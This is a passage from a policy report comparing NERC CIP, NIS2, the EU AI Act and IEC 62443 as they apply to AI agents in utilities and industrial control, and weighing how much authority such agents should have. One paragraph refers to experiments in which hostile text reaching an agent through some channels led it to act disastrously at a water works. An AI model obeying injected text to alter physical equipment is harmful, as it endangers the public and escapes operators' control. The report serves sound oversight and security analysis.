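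Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists "high-autonomy agents" among the Act's high-risk systems, but autonomy alone doesn't make a system high-risk under the Act. A simple AI pressure alarm could therefore face stricter rules than a maintenance agent that edits sensor settings.

### IEC 62443 and its security levels

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant owners, service providers and equipment makers. The plant owner divides the network into zones and chooses a target security level for each, based on the kind of attacker it expects.

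| Level | Attacker | Identity checks required of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach by accident or casually | Human users identify themselves, possibly as a group |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills | Each person has a unique identity, and programs and devices must also identify themselves |
| 3 | A sophisticated attacker with industrial skills and moderate resources | Multi-factor authentication from untrusted networks, and a unique identity for each program and device |
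| 4 | The same skills with extensive resources and high motivation | Multi-factor authentication for people on every network |

The standard distinguishes between the target security level for a plant, the level its equipment can support, and the level it achieves. The achieved level is lower than the equipment can support if security features stay switched off.

AI makes it harder to choose a level. Levels 2 and 3 differ partly in whether the attacker is assumed to have industrial skills, and the American agencies warned in August that AI had sharply reduced the expertise needed to attack Siemens controllers. A plant that chose level 2 because it expected unskilled intruders should reconsider that choice.

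CISA aligned its zero-trust guide with IEC 62443, and NERC used the standard as a benchmark when it reviewed its own rules. Neither step makes the standard compulsory. The example works could make it binding on its optimiser's vendor by stating in the contract which part of the standard, and which level, the vendor must meet.

### The four sets of rules compared

| | Who is bound | Human accounts | Vendor access | AI agents | Changes to models |
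|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Registered grid companies, with lighter rules for low-impact sites | Background checks, quarterly reviews, removal within 24 hours | Utilities must be able to detect and end sessions | No specific rule | Covered only if the utility treats the model as controlled software |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large companies in listed sectors | Access control, multi-factor authentication where appropriate | Supplier security | No specific rule | General rules on secure development and maintenance |
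| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and users of high-risk AI | A competent person oversees the AI | No specific rule | Covered if used as a safety component | Substantial modifications need a new assessment |
| IEC 62443 | Whoever accepts it by contract or must follow it by regulation | Unique identities from level 2 | A separate part for service providers | Covered as programs, which need identities from level 2 | General change control |

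IEC 62443 comes closest to requiring an identity for an AI agent, and the AI Act comes closest to controlling changes to the agent's model. Neither has a specific rule on how much an agent may change in an hour.

### Who falls outside the rules

The *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (NERC, 2026) found that most of the OT used for generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside NERC's medium- and high-impact rules. Individual solar and wind farms are small, but twenty 150 MW wind farms together produce 3 GW, as much as the European grid's control reserve. NERC requires multi-factor authentication for remote access at medium- and high-impact sites but only suggests it at low-impact ones. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that NERC has started to change this and that a team of industry volunteers first met on 8 May.

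The CIP standards don't cover American water utilities. Federal law requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic systems, but doesn't set rules for accounts. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in routine inspections, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued.

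If the rules were extended to small sites, those sites would still lack the staff to follow them. A site with one engineer can't have one person propose a change and another approve it, and in a quarterly review that engineer would mostly confirm her own decisions. Haddad asked FERC to support small utilities and set up regional security centres. Shared staff at these centres would probably help a small site more than another document to complete, but a centre with access to every site would need the same caps as a vendor.

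The rules are also designed for accounts that belong to people. NERC's quarterly check covers "individuals", and an AI agent has no criminal record to check or departure date to trigger the 24-hour deadline. If a utility treats the agent's login as a user account, it might not have to review the agent's permissions until 15 months after the account is created. NERC defines interactive remote access as access by a person, so the multi-factor rule may not cover an agent that connects by itself. The vendor-session rule is better designed because it includes connections between programs.

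The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that governance designed for people doesn't always work for AI agents. According to a 2026 notice from FERC, the CIP standards specify the required results and let utilities choose how to achieve them. A utility can therefore include its agents in the reviews now, but an auditor may have little basis for objecting if it doesn't.

Responsibility often does not extend beyond the operator, even when a supplier controls the model. NERC found that many generators allow remote access by third parties that are not registered with it, so it can't enforce its standards against those companies directly. Respondents to the industry survey Buchanan presents ranked unregistered operators last of 21 risks and attacks on AI tools 18th. The ranking is weak evidence because only 88 people answered, the scores were close together, and roughly half of them complained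 about the number of risks.

NERC is considering separate "100-series" standards for cloud and third-party systems. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that they will affect contracts with vendors. The EU places duties directly on suppliers through the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but most of their other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act start in December 2027.

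### What audits and penalties reveal

Outsiders can't tell from published data how well utilities follow the access rules, including how often they miss the 24-hour deadline. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against a group of utilities for 127 violations of the CIP standards, including the rules on personnel access. Since September 2020, however, FERC and NERC have reasonably kept filings about CIP violations confidential so that attackers can't use them.

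Incident reports are even less informative. NERC received a single qualifying report for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *critical infrastructure protection (CIP)* news page. The reporting rule covers only certain incidents at certain systems, so this figure isn't a count of intrusions at American utilities. The same page reports that FERC's auditors found continuing risks from third-party cloud services. For water, the best figure is still the inspection result described earlier, which doesn't separate access violations from other kinds.

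Regulators are only beginning to find out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare those policies with common governance frameworks. If the utilities describe each system's permissions, the inventory could show which systems only advise and which can change equipment.

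### Three government guides

Much of the advice in earlier sections comes from three documents with different audiences.

| Guide | Authors | Scope | Main position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, December 2025 | Nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK | Machine learning, language models and AI agents in OT | Use AI only where it suits the need, keep people responsible for safety and be able to run without it |
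| *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, April 2026 | CISA and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, with the FBI | Access and network security in OT, mainly for US government bodies | Assume an intruder is inside, but adapt office security so that it doesn't endanger the process |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 | Six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Agents built on language models, mainly in office IT | Start small, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

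The zero-trust guide has no section on AI agents, and the agent guide barely covers physical processes. CISA notes in the December guide that international technical standards for AI are also designed mostly for office systems. A company that wants to connect an agent to a controller therefore has to combine the three documents itself.

All of this guidance is voluntary, but advice can become binding later. Crowell & Moring suggest that the May guide could influence the cybersecurity requirements in US government contracts for AI.

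### How much authority AI should have

The May guide would keep agents away from most work that affects a physical process. Some companies already give AI far more authority. K-water's software sets chemical doses, and Yokogawa's runs a gas treatment unit directly. A week after the guide appeared, China's government published a policy that sets out safety principles for AI agents and promotes their use. The policy is part of a wider plan for AI to reach 90% integration in key industries by 2030.

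The conflict is limited because the May guide mainly addresses language-model agents, while K-water's and Yokogawa's systems are each trained for one process. The December guide covers these systems and advises plants to limit AI's active control without a person in the loop. Where software sets a dose every few minutes, this advice makes sense only if people approve the model and its range beforehand. The disagreement is sharper over a language-model agent like the one at the water works, which could work on many tasks and systems.

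The best argument for the restriction is that nobody can yet measure the danger well enough to accept it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that the results of current tests can change with small differences in wording, and that the tests only partly reflect real conditions. The experiments described earlier support this, since the same model could behave safely or disastrously depending on which channel carried the hostile text. Mistakes in a water supply are also harder to reverse than most in office software. Waiting means giving up some efficiency, but conventional control already works.

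The best argument for giving AI wider authority is that keeping it out could leave the public less safe, if it makes fewer dangerous mistakes than human operators and a separate mechanism limits the damage from those it does make. Operators get tired, make typing errors and miss alarms, and K-water's software responds to a sudden change in the water much faster than its operators could. The argument is strongest for small works with nobody on site at night. It is less convincing than it could be because vendors publish savings more readily than failures.

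The May guide itself allows for a compromise. It recommends expanding an agent's autonomy in stages and describes approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. For now, the restriction to low-risk work seems right for language-model agents that can write to a plant's control systems, but too broad for a narrow optimiser with independent limits.

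Operating records could settle part of the dispute if AI and human operators were measured the same way, such as by dangerous commands per 10,000 hours. If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous command, the true rate is below about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 hours would therefore take 30,000 hours without a dangerous command. That is almost three and a half years at one plant, or about a month across the 43 plants K-water lists.

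The calculation assumes that failures are independent and conditions stay the same. Plants that run the same model may all fail in the same storm, so a dry month across 43 plants would prove much less than the formula suggests. The records would need to include storms, broken sensors and model updates. Hours without failure are also weak evidence that an agent can withstand deliberate attacks, so that needs separate tests by people who keep changing their methods as the agent improves. If language-model agents matched trained operators in both the operating records and the attack tests, and independent limits caught their remaining errors, the case for confining them to low-risk tasks would be much weaker.
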